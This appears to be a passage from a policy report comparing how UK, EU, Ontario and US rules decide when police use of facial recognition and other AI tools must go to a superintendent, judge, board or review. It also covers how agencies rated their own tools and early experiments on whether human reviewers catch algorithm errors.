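A threshold based on the seriousness of an offence is harder to apply to protests, because most of the people the cameras scan are doing nothing wrong. The Home Office suggested that facial recognition might be justified if footage of a protest showed a violent assault, or before a protest if it helped to keep the event safe. Liberty opposes any use at protests. It cites a 2019 report by the London Policing Ethics Panel, in which 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where they knew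 police were using live facial recognition. What people say they would do is weak evidence of what they do, but if the deterrent effect is real, an authorising officer can prevent it only by not allowing the cameras at the protest, since checking each match more carefully will not remove it.

In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), Russian police had used facial recognition against a peaceful protester accused of an administrative offence. The European Court of Human Rights found violations of his privacy and freedom of expression, and held that live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification. Gikay concludes that a deployment should not be justified solely by minor public order offences, such as causing intentional harassment, alarm or distress, which carries a maximum sentence of six months.

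### Meaningful involvement and the power to override

Data protection law regulates decisions that a machine effectively makes alone. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The rules for law enforcement apply when such a decision has a legal or similarly significant adverse effect on someone. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act sets no minimum review time, reviewer rank or reversal rate, but ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

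If a decision is solely automated, police must normally inform the person and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Police can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then be meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A solely automated decision that uses especially sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies a person, also needs that person's explicit consent or a basis in law.

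A stop that follows a live facial recognition alert probably falls outside these rules, because officers check the alert and decide whether to approach. But if an operator can reject alerts yet approves every one after a one-second glance, never really considering rejection, a court might not regard that involvement as meaningful. A low reversal rate alone would not prove that the operator's review lacks real consideration. Inserting known false matches and checking whether the operator rejects them would be a better test.

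The EU's equivalent for police is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the 2016 law on data protection in criminal justice. It prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless legislation authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The 2025 Act relaxed a similar prohibition in UK law for decisions that do not use sensitive data, requiring safeguards instead of specific legal authority. An EU directive on airline passenger data requires staff to review each automated match.

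Article 14(4) of the AI Act deals directly with overrides. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes most facial recognition for identifying people at a distance and several policing tools. Suppliers must make it possible for the people overseeing the system to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
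- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure

The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU law therefore addresses several of the obstacles that Gaube and colleagues identified, including reviewers' lack of permission to act on problems they see. It guarantees the ability to override but doesn't ensure that reviewers use it well. A police force could satisfy Article 14(4) with trained staff, clear screens and a working stop button, even if the staff accepted every false match.

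Article 14(5) also forbids anyone to act on a remote biometric identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If only one of them confirms the match, nobody may act on it, much as under the Home Office's first immigration procedure. The rule does not require anyone to refer the disagreement to a superior.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself merely because it is short of staff. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, the person operating the system can be one of the two checkers, and it may be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. "Separately" suggests that each checker should form their own judgement, but the article does not expressly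 require the force to hide the first answer from the second checker, so their errors may still be correlated.

### Outside approval in the EU

Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. Finally, they may use it to find people suspected of offences listed in the Act. Even in these cases, national legislation must allow the use, and a member state can adopt stricter rules or decline to allow it at all.

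Even within these exceptions, a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding must approve each use in advance. The judge or authority must be satisfied, from objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must consider whether it is limited to what is strictly necessary in time, area and the people sought. A watchlist of 17,000 names with no particular link to the location would be hard to justify under this test.

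In a justified emergency, police can start using the system before requesting approval, but they must submit the request without undue delay, within 24 hours at the latest. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data, results and outputs. An urgent operation as long as the Wood Green deployment, which lasted just over five hours, could finish before the request was due, so a refusal could come too late to halt it. Deletion would prevent further use of the data, but it would not undo a police stop or the disruption to someone's day.

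Article 26(10) covers searches of recorded images when investigators are looking for a particular suspect or convicted person. Police need approval from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They can request it before the search or up to 48 hours afterwards. If the authority refuses, police must stop using the system for that purpose and delete the personal data linked to the search.

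Police do not need outside approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they base it on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. For example, a detective with clear footage of a stranger committing a robbery could probably compare his face with custody photographs without approval. The detective would probably need approval to search weeks of station footage for a named suspect's face. The escalation threshold depends on the purpose of the search, not on how convincing the match is.

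Articles 5 and 26 also prohibit police from basing a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the output of these systems. Police therefore still need to check each match, even when an operation has judicial approval.

The ban in Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. Articles 14 and 26 were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for systems like these until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

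### Internal rank or independent authorisation

Liberty wants the UK to adopt the EU model for live facial recognition: a short list of permitted purposes, independent authorisation for every use and the 24-hour rule for emergencies. Big Brother Watch would prefer a complete ban on police use, but wants the EU rules as a minimum if Parliament allows police to use the technology. It objects that live facial recognition checks the identity of everyone who passes, without any suspicion against them. Even a fully independent authorisation procedure would not resolve this objection, because police would still be checking people they do not suspect.

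Liberty points out that UK law already requires outside approval for some other intrusive powers. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the most intrusive warrants need a "double lock" of approval from both a minister and a Judicial Commissioner. The commissioner considers necessity and proportionality, including whether the authorities could get the information by less intrusive means. Surveillance under these warrants is covert, whereas people may be able to avoid a camera van with signs beside it. But a warrant usually concerns specified targets or premises, while a live deployment scans thousands of people whom the police do not suspect of anything.

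Gikay would keep the superintendent's approval for most deployments, arguing that the system is generally effective and that there is no evidence of it failing. The lack of such evidence is a reasonable objection to replacing the system on principle alone, but it does not show that the system works. Assessing the superintendents' decisions would require knowing how many requests they refused or narrowed, what happened afterwards, and how an independent authoriser would have decided the same requests.

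His alternative is a graduated model:

1. Searches to identify vulnerable people, such as missing children, would not need to meet a seriousness threshold.
2. Other uses would have to address serious harm, judged by factors such as the offence, the urgency, the number of victims and how often the offence occurs.
3. Minor offences alone would not justify a live deployment or a search of a non-police database. Police could include people wanted for minor offences in a deployment aimed mainly at serious ones, and could still search police databases.
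4. An independent authority could exceptionally approve a use that the third rule would exclude.

Gikay and the campaigners disagree most concretely on the third rule. Big Brother Watch says that police who justify a deployment by serious crime should not be allowed to add related people wanted for lesser offences to the watchlist. Gikay's model would allow this as long as the serious offences remained the main purpose. A watchlist might then contain 500 people wanted for violent crimes and several thousand wanted for minor ones, with no outside approval. Each extra name creates another chance of a false match and another person whom officers may stop for something trivial, even though the cameras scan the same crowd either way.

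The model's choice of cases for the independent authority is also odd. The authority would review exceptional requests to pursue minor offences, while a superintendent could approve cameras near a hospital or a demonstration if the target was a serious offender. The rule is clear because anyone can look up an offence's maximum sentence, but the most intrusive deployments may not be the ones aimed at minor offences.

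Gikay cites guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the EU body that coordinates data protection regulators, to support combining internal and independent approval. The guidelines recognise both as possible safeguards and add that authorisation may be necessary where the interference is severe. They are consistent with his model, but the later AI Act requires outside approval for every permitted live use by police.

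The practical argument for keeping decisions within the police is speed. A suspect may leave the area while a superintendent waits for a judge, and Gikay argues that internal authorisation preserves efficiency. But urgent cases can have their own rule, as they do in the EU and in the College's guidance. The argument is weaker for routine deployments, which police usually have time to plan. Liberty proposes announcing these deployments 14 days ahead, except in urgent cases, which could give an independent authority time to examine the watchlist and location.

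Volume is a bigger obstacle than speed to independent authorisation of retrospective searches. The Police National Database handles over 25,000 a month, so independent checks of ten minutes each would occupy about 28 people full time, not counting cover for urgent cases at night. Liberty accepts that independent authorisation is not feasible for these searches, and so asks for less here than Article 26(10) of the EU AI Act requires. The EU requirement is more manageable than these figures suggest, because its exception for initial identification would cover many searches for an unknown offender.

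Searches of passport and immigration photographs already have a decision-maker outside the police force. Home Office staff run them on the police's behalf, for serious crime, national security or the protection of life. They must be satisfied that:

- the search is in the public interest and likely to achieve its aim
- the police have exhausted reasonable, less intrusive alternatives
- the intrusion is proportionate
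- the Home Office can lawfully share the results

Home Office staff are separate from the investigating force but work for the department responsible for policing, so this is not independent authorisation in Liberty's sense. The consultation asked whether a senior officer or an independent body should approve such searches, and whether either should review the records later. Later review takes less work because a reviewer can check a sample, but it cannot prevent the first wrongful search.

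### What the planned UK law leaves undecided

On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) set out the government's response to the consultation. Ministers intend to create a statutory framework that gives specific powers and obligations to organisations authorised to use biometric technologies, and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The consultation received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate email responses, which the department did not treat as representative of the public, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

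Under the plans, the law would require police use of facial recognition to be intelligence-led and proportionate, so that officers use it only when they believe wanted people could be present in an area. The word "could" makes this a weak limit, because with a watchlist of 17,000 people, at least one could be present on almost any busy London street. Requiring police to give reasons for expecting particular people would restrict deployments much more. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reported a clearer example of a case below the threshold. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she would not expect police to use the technology to find her over an unpaid parking fine.

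In extreme cases, the new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, welcomed the plans in the Home Office announcement and supported both independent oversight and a police officer making the final decision. His position is compatible with letting a superintendent decide on each deployment.

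William Webster, the government's independent adviser on police biometrics, had already asked for rules that put principles such as necessity and proportionality into practice. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026) called the new law a once-in-a-generation opportunity. He then welcomed the government's direction in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026), but raised questions it had left open: how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether each application of the technology was effective and acceptable, which safeguards would be in the Act itself instead of a code of practice, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. He had seen differences between forces at recent live deployments, so forces may reach different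 decisions under the same national wording.

It is also unclear how the new body will fit with existing regulators. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO supports responsible police use but insists that data protection law must remain central. A force could therefore still breach data protection law even with a superintendent's approval and the new body's confidence.

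The government plans to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, which ministers had not laid before Parliament when Webster made his statement on 17 November 2026. In July, the Home Secretary was still "nailing down" the details, according to Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. MPs opened a wider inquiry into police technology on 25 November (Home Affairs Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026). For now, police in England and Wales work under the College's guidance and their own policies. A force may also consult an ethics committee, but the College's authorisation rule does not require the committee's consent for deployment.

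### Ambiguous matches and the main rules compared

None of the provisions in the table below defines an "ambiguous" match or requires police to escalate one. The two-person rule comes closest, since it prevents action when the checkers disagree. A legislature could define ambiguity by a range of scores, poor image quality or disagreement between independent checkers. For now, whether police seek a second opinion on a doubtful match depends mainly on local procedure.

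| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Urgency exception | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College of Policing guidance | Live deployment | Superintendent or above | An inspector can authorise it, then a superintendent confirms or stops it | Cameras do not start, or they stop |
| Home Office policy on passport and immigration photographs | Police request for a face search | Home Office staff | None in the published criteria | No search |
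| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A person who reviews it, normally at the subject's request | No general one, but police can withhold safeguards to protect an investigation if a person reconsiders the decision | The reviewer can change the decision or uphold it |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Solely automated decision with a significant or adverse legal effect | Legislature, which must provide for human intervention | None | Police may not make the decision by automation alone |
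| AI Act, Article 5(3) | Each permitted live use | Judge or independent authority | Start first, request approval within 24 hours | Stop and delete data, results and outputs |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Acting on a remote biometric identification | Two competent people | None for urgency, but legislation can exempt law enforcement | No action on the identification |
| AI Act, Article 26(10) | Targeted search of recorded images, except initial identification | Judicial authority or binding administrative authority | Request approval within 48 hours | Stop and delete linked personal data |

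## Risk tiers that send a whole system to a board

Before a police force starts using an AI tool, its policy may require someone to rate the tool's risk, and the rating determines who has to approve it. The escalation threshold is then the boundary between two risk tiers, and a tool rated just below it may never be reviewed by anyone outside the force.

Policies of this kind are easy to compare in Ontario, Canada. The province has no framework for police AI, so each police board writes its own, according to Global News' *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework*.

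### Toronto's five tiers

*Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2022, amended January 2024), a policy of the Toronto Police Services Board, sorts AI tools into five tiers. The board is a civilian body that sets policy for the city's police and oversees the chief. The table gives shortened criteria for each tier, and a tool needs to meet only one of them to enter that tier.

| Tier | Criteria | Consequence |
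|---|---|---|
| Extreme | No qualified person checks the output before consequential action; mass surveillance; predicting whether a person or group will offend; data from illegal or unknown sources; data from street stops made to collect identifying information; could slow an operator's reaction when lives are at risk; likely to harm people or affect their rights through bias or other flaws, despite precautions | Police may not use it |
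| High | Links biometrics to personal information; could help identify people to arrest, detain or question; suggests where to send police resources; data that are biased, poor, of unknown quality or open to tampering; not fully explainable; would be moderate but lacks independent validation | Board must approve it first |
| Moderate | The person checking the output may struggle to spot bias or errors; trained on the force's own data | Board must approve it first |
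| Low | None of the above, but helps staff make administrative decisions about the public | Chief informs the board of the decision to use it |
| Minimal | Everything else | No report to the board |

A new tool goes through the following steps:

1. An officer or civilian employee who wants to use it asks for approval. An existing tool counts as new if the force gives it a new purpose or substantially different data.
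2. The chief has the tool's risk assessed before the force applies for funding, accepts the tool as a gift or signs an agreement.
3. If the rating is high or moderate, the chief reports to the board. The report covers 16 items, including the reason for the rating, evidence of accuracy, a plan for reducing harm, and feedback from the privacy commissioner, independent experts and affected communities.
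4. The board can ask for an independent review or more analysis, allow a pilot, or approve the tool with conditions.
5. The chief reports on results within 15 months of full deployment, and again within 27 months if the tool is high-risk. The board then decides whether the force may keep using it.

The board's powers are binding. The force cannot buy or use a high- or moderate-risk tool without the board's approval, so the board can stop a tool by withholding approval, even though its listed options do not include outright refusal. Assessing a tool before purchase also helps, because a force that has already paid for a system has a strong reason to defend it.

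The weak point is that the chief is responsible for the rating. When the chief rates a tool low, the board learns of it after the decision, along with an explanation. The public can raise concerns through the board's website, and the executive director must promptly tell the board about any concern that probably means a rating is too low. But outsiders need to know enough about a tool to object to its rating, and the force has to publish only the name, the maker and a brief description of a low-risk tool.

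### How Toronto rated its own tools

The Toronto Police Service rates one tool in its public inventory as high-risk. This is NeoFace Reveal, made by the company NEC, which compares a suspect's image with custody photographs. Two trained analysts operate it and pass possible matches to an investigator, who must make further inquiries. The force rates the other five entries low:

- a fingerprint system that compares prints from crime scenes with those of known offenders
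- AutoVu, a number plate reader on parking enforcement vehicles
- Axon plate readers on front-line police vehicles, at the pilot stage
- BriefCam, which searches long videos for objects and number plates, at the testing stage
- TNET, an automated assistant for people who call the non-emergency line, at the testing stage

The fingerprint rating is hard to reconcile with the criteria. A fingerprint database links biometrics to personal information and helps identify people for arrest, and either feature should put it in the high tier. A board official told MPs that anything using facial recognition or other biometrics counted as high-risk, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The inventory also describes both systems as using a fixed algorithm to suggest candidates, which a trained examiner then checks. The criteria don't include how long a technology has been in use, though the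 force may regard fingerprint matching as better established.

The Axon plate readers are harder to rate. An officer who receives an alert about a stolen car may well stop and question the driver, which suggests a high rating. The force could reply that the software identifies a vehicle, not a person, and that it does not keep plates that aren't on the list.

TNET could fall into almost any risk tier. Someone who dials the wrong number in an emergency may reach the software first, and it should pass the call to the 911 line. If it is slow to recognise the emergency, a strict assessor could put it in the extreme tier, as a tool that slows an operator's reaction when a life is at risk.

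The force published its ratings before it had a final procedure for producing them. A Toronto Police Services Board (2024) agenda lists the new AI procedure in May 2024, four months after the board considered the inventory, although a draft had been open for comment since November 2022.

### The objection that the criteria are imprecise

The Public Interest Advocacy Centre (2021), a Canadian consumer and privacy group, had warned about this kind of discretion when the board consulted on a draft. It wanted more specific descriptions of the systems that belong in each tier and several criteria moved to higher tiers. The table compares the draft (Toronto Police Services Board, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2021) with the group's requests and the policy as amended in 2024.

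| Criterion | Draft | Requested tier | Amended policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor or biased data | High | Extreme | High |
| Not fully explainable | High | Extreme | High |
| Checker may struggle to spot bias or errors | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Suggests how to allocate resources | Moderate | High | High |
| Helps with decisions about the public | Low | At least moderate | Low, for administrative decisions |
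| Predicts whether individuals will offend | Not listed | High | Extreme |

The board moved one criterion as the group requested and went further than the group on predicting crime by individuals. It didn't add other uses that the group wanted in the high tier, such as detecting emotions or judging the reliability of evidence. The group may not have prompted all the changes, since Ontario's human rights and law reform commissions also commented.

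The group argued that it made no sense to ban tools likely to cause harm through bias while allowing tools trained on biased data. The board's position is defensible, because developers can sometimes correct for a known bias, and a ban on data "known or thought" to be biased might rule out almost anything trained on police records. But the board must then judge whether the correction has worked.

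The criteria are still imprecise. The board added a definition of explainability that requires users to be able to understand a result, why the software reached it and how different inputs would have changed it. Few people could do that for a modern face-matching system, so a strict assessor would put most complex software in the high tier, while a lenient one might accept a general description from the supplier. The word "administrative" also left a gap because, if it is read literally, a tool that helps with operational decisions and meets none of the higher criteria is minimal-risk and gets less scrutiny than one that helps with paperwork.

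The Public Interest Advocacy Centre also complained, in its summary *PIAC Comments on the Toronto Police Services Board's new AI Policy*, that a review every five years was far too infrequent. The policy now requires a review every two years for high-risk tools but keeps the five-year interval for moderate-risk ones. It still leaves the chief to decide which precautions each tier needs.

### York, Hamilton and Durham

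In York, north of Toronto, the police chief needs the board's approval for tools in risk classes three and four under the York Regional Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy* (2026), which defines the classes in an attachment. The policy bans any new tool that poses a real risk of significant harm to the community or would compromise the legitimacy of the board or the force. The chief must report publicly one year after deploying a class four tool and two years after deploying a class three tool.

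The Hamilton Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Policy* (2026), in effect since July, requires a report and board approval for AI tools with "moderate, high or critical" risk, but does not define those terms. The chief must use "appropriate industry standard" assessment tools, so the choice of tool may determine the threshold. According to a background note attached to the policy, a board cannot properly oversee a technology without defining risk categories for it, and by that standard Hamilton's policy is incomplete. The Niagara Regional Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2026) uses the same three terms.

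Durham, east of Toronto, has no tiers. The Durham Regional Police Service Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires the chief to seek the board's approval before adopting or using any AI technology, even one rated low risk. The chief still assesses the risk, and the force may not buy or use a tool that poses a serious risk of harm or bias.

Durham's rule is the simplest to apply, and it removes the most obvious reason to underrate a tool's risk. It may also fill the board's meetings with trivial software, such as transcription programs, and leave less time for facial recognition. Disputes may also shift to what counts as AI. Durham's definition covers tools that use public information to aid or replace human decisions, and people could disagree about whether that includes a spreadsheet with a forecasting function.

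### Ethics committees in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales have a softer threshold. The College of Policing's *Governance*, part of its guidance on building AI tools, "strongly encourages" an independent ethics committee when a data protection impact assessment or other risk assessment indicates a high risk of harm to people's fundamental rights, freedoms and interests. The police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, should convene the committee through their office. It should have an independent chair and include academics, people with policing backgrounds and members who reflect the diversity of the area.

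For lower-risk tools, the College still recommends an ethical scrutiny forum separate from the project team. The force should also tell the commissioner's office about every AI tool in advance, whatever its risk. The commissioner can therefore question a low rating before deployment, whereas Toronto's board learns of a low rating only after the chief has decided to use the tool.

The committee only advises, and the chief constable decides whether to deploy. The College encourages forces to have a committee but does not require one, so a high rating doesn't strictly trigger escalation. The force should record the committee's advice and how it affected the final decision, which would at least let an outsider see when a chief constable had ignored the advice.

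The data protection assessment is a reasonable trigger because forces already have to do one for high-risk processing of personal data. But someone inside the force usually writes it, and it may be less thorough on problems beyond personal data, such as a tool that sends patrols to the wrong neighbourhood.

INTERPOL and UNICRI, a United Nations research institute on crime and justice, offer police a more structured method in their toolkit for responsible AI. Staff use a questionnaire to score the likelihood and impact of possible harms, and the scores are combined into a rating. The questionnaire makes it harder to overlook a type of harm, but the people filling it in may be the ones who want to use the AI system. The toolkit is voluntary, so each agency must decide which scores require approval and from whom.

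### "High-impact AI" in US federal agencies

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), by Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office. Under its main threshold, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, privacy, safety or access to government services.

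Agencies must presume that certain uses qualify. In law enforcement, these include:

- identifying suspects and matching faces, fingerprints, irises or gaits
- assessing the risk that individuals pose, and forecasting crime
- tracking people, or following private vehicles over time in public places
- monitoring social media and applying digital forensic techniques
- informing decisions on bail, sentencing, parole and probation

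A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. For high-impact uses, the agency must test the tool before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and invite feedback. It must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". The memorandum does not specify the reviewer's rank or how often a reviewer should reject outputs, and it creates no rights for the public.

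In a US agency, a high rating mainly adds work for the people who already make the decision about a tool. It does not send the tool to an outside body, whereas in Toronto a high rating moves the decision up to the board. Large US agencies must have an AI governance board that includes legal, privacy and civil rights officials, but the memorandum does not require it to approve each tool. An employee who did not help develop the tool reviews the impact assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Agencies should give responsibility for accepting risk to trained officials at the lowest appropriate level.

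An agency can avoid some or all of these duties in three ways:

- **Rebutting the presumption.** An official tells the agency's chief AI officer in writing that the tool doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. The chief AI officer can disagree.
- **A waiver.** The chief AI officer finds that a requirement would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. They cannot delegate this decision, must report it to the budget office within 30 days and must recertify it every year.
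- **A pilot.** The chief AI officer certifies a trial of limited scale and duration. People should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should apply the safeguards where practicable.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the tools. They must also publish a summary of each rebuttal and waiver with the reasons for it, as far as the law allows.

### What the 2026 inventories disclosed

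In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security listed more than 200 AI uses in its annual inventory. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that the department rated 51 as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not". Officials had therefore exempted nearly half of the 97 uses that were high-impact or presumed to be.

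The usual reason was that the tool only supported a decision. One example is ELITE, a Palantir system that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department said ELITE's outputs were limited to address data and were not a principal basis for significant decisions. But an error in an address could send officers to the wrong family's home.

MeriTalk counted 86 law enforcement uses, a large part of the inventory. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), the department classified 35 law enforcement uses as high-impact. The rest were not necessarily exempted, because the presumption of high impact covers only certain law enforcement functions.

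Mobile Fortify, a phone app for identifying people in the field, was among the high-impact tools. Agents use it to photograph faces or capture fingerprints. The app sends the images to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. The border agency says its own traveller verification systems mainly serve borders, airports and trusted-traveller programmes, so the app brings similar face matching to street encounters, where an agent may have less time and a poorer image.

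Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used the app since May 2025. FedScoop reported that eight months later, ICE had not finished the impact assessment or the plans for monitoring harm, and had neither a suitable fail-safe nor an appeal process. In a letter published by EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, a coalition had already complained that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. The high-impact rating was probably correct, but it did not stop ICE from using the app before the safeguards were ready, because the memorandum gave agencies a year to comply.

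Neither Homeland Security nor the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, had published an updated inventory when the deadline passed, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Neither responded to the outlet's questions. The safeguards may still have been in place, but nobody outside the departments could check whether the departments had stopped using tools that fell short.

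Homeland Security published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department had generally filled in the safeguard sections for its high-impact tools. It had also changed several entries:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers to "determined not" high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had previously supplied.
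- ICE moved its licence plate tool back to pilot status, although it had been operational since September 2025. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress".
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool, which the January inventory listed as not yet deployed, had been in use since June 2025.
- The Transportation Security Administration upgraded a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact, but described an appeal process as not applicable.
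- ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which had rated immigrants from one to five on their likelihood of absconding.

The licence plate change is the most troubling of these. An agency can have good reasons to return a tool to pilot status, for example if testing reveals errors and it cuts the number of users. But the public record does not show whether ICE reduced its use. If agents kept using the tool as before, the new label removed most of the duties without reducing the risk. Drivers also have no practical way to opt out of a camera that reads their plates.

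Retiring the Hurricane Score probably affected decisions more directly, because staff could no longer consult it. The department gave no public reason for retiring the score, so it is unclear whether the memorandum was a factor.

Other agencies made similar changes around the deadline. The Department of Energy reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, and the Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact tools or returned them to pre-deployment status. Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had one, for a document search tool that it did not classify as high-impact. Waivers may have been rare because agencies could meet the requirements, or because changing a tool's label was easier than justifying a waiver.

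### One tool under three schemes

Suppose an agency wants software that reads domestic abuse reports and ranks suspects by their chance of committing another serious assault. Each week, a team would visit the 20 people at the top of the list.

| Scheme | Likely rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Extreme, because it predicts reoffending | The force may not use it |
| College of Policing | High risk, if the data protection assessment finds a high risk to rights | An independent ethics committee advises and the chief constable decides |
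| M-25-21 | High-impact, because it assesses individuals' risk and determines whom the team visits | The agency can use it with testing, oversight and a route of appeal |

Small changes to the tool can change its rating. If the software instead ranked victims by their chance of being assaulted again, it might use the same reports and send the team to the same homes. But it would no longer predict who will offend, so its Toronto rating would probably drop from extreme to high, the level for a tool that suggests where to send resources, and the board could approve it. The US rating would not change, because the presumption covers risk assessments about any individual.

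Suppose the tool ranks suspects again, but officers read each file before deciding whom to visit. Toronto would still ban it. A US official could argue that the ranking was no longer a principal basis for the decision, as Homeland Security did for many of its tools. That argument is sound only if officers use the files to decide. If they visit the top 20 people on the list almost every week, automation bias has made the ranking the principal basis in practice. The agency could test this by reordering some old cases and checking whether officers still chose the same people.

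In England and Wales, neither change would automatically alter the result, because the trigger is the assessor's overall view of the risk. This makes the threshold harder to evade by rewording the tool's purpose, but it also means two police forces could reach opposite conclusions about the same software.

### The incentive to classify low

The agency that rates a tool usually bears the expense and delay of the review that a high rating triggers, while the public bears most of the harm from a low rating. Suppose a tool has a 10% chance of causing harm that counts as a loss of 100, and a review that would certainly prevent the harm counts as a loss of 5. The expected harm is 10, so the review is worthwhile. But if the agency would feel only 30% of the harm, through lawsuits or bad publicity, its expected loss is 3, which is less than the 5 it would lose to the review, so the review looks like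 a waste. Even an honest assessor can rate a tool too low if they notice the delay to their project more than the harm to a stranger.

In Toronto, a high rating requires a 16-item report, consultations, a public vote and two years of monitoring, while a low rating requires only informing the board and adding a short entry to a web page.

Downgrades alone do not prove that agencies are avoiding review. Energy's decision on Copilot may have corrected an overcautious rating of office software, and the upgrade of Answer Engine shows that ratings can also rise. Checking whether staff stopped using a tool or added safeguards, rather than only changing its label, would better show whether the threshold had an effect. An auditor could also ask independent assessors to rate a sample of tools without seeing the agency's ratings, then check whether the agency's were consistently lower.

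Publishing the reasons for each low rating would also help. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, told FedScoop that a written justification was the minimum standard for any downgrade. M-25-21 already requires one, so the department has not met the requirement for the traveller identity tool unless it has published an explanation elsewhere.

A force can also avoid a rating, perhaps unintentionally, by never submitting the tool for assessment. Toronto's auditor general found in *Audit of the Toronto Police Service's Information Technology Governance* (Anderson, 2026) that the police had few technical controls to stop staff using unauthorised AI tools and did not actively monitor access to them. Suppliers were also adding AI features to software the force already owned. The policy relies on staff to recognise new AI and ask for approval, but they had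 no mandatory training on using AI responsibly.

Anderson also found weaknesses in the checks made after privacy assessments. For five systems holding personal data, the force lacked records showing that it had dealt with all the privacy problems before the systems went live. The audit does not identify these as AI tools, but a board that approves an AI tool on condition that the force fixes a problem would need the same kind of record to confirm the fix.

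## Controlled experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Unlike the police, researchers running an experiment know the right answer to every case, so they can plant errors and count how many a reviewer catches. The results are fairly consistent for one person working with an algorithm, but there is less evidence about adding a second reviewer, and it comes mostly from forensic science.

### Risk scores

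Ben Green and Yiling Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019), an early experiment on risk scores, recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants estimated the risk of releasing criminal defendants before trial, some with an algorithm's prediction and some without. Those who saw the prediction were still less accurate than the algorithm alone, and they were poor judges of both its accuracy and their own. The scores also led to higher estimates for black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

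The racial difference is a problem for any rule that relies on reviewers to guard against a biased tool, because reviewers may add a bias the tool does not have. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Judges have more information and more at stake, so they may use the scores differently.

### Face matches with an answer attached

The average person gets 10–30% of pairs wrong in standard tests that involve comparing photographs of strangers, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. A reviewer therefore starts with a high error rate even before an algorithm is involved.

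Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether seeing an answer influences a person's own. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. One group had no help. The other two saw a label beside each pair, "same person" or "different people". One of these groups was told the labels came from a computer, and the other that they came from a human. Each pair carried each label for half of these volunteers, so the labels were right half the time.

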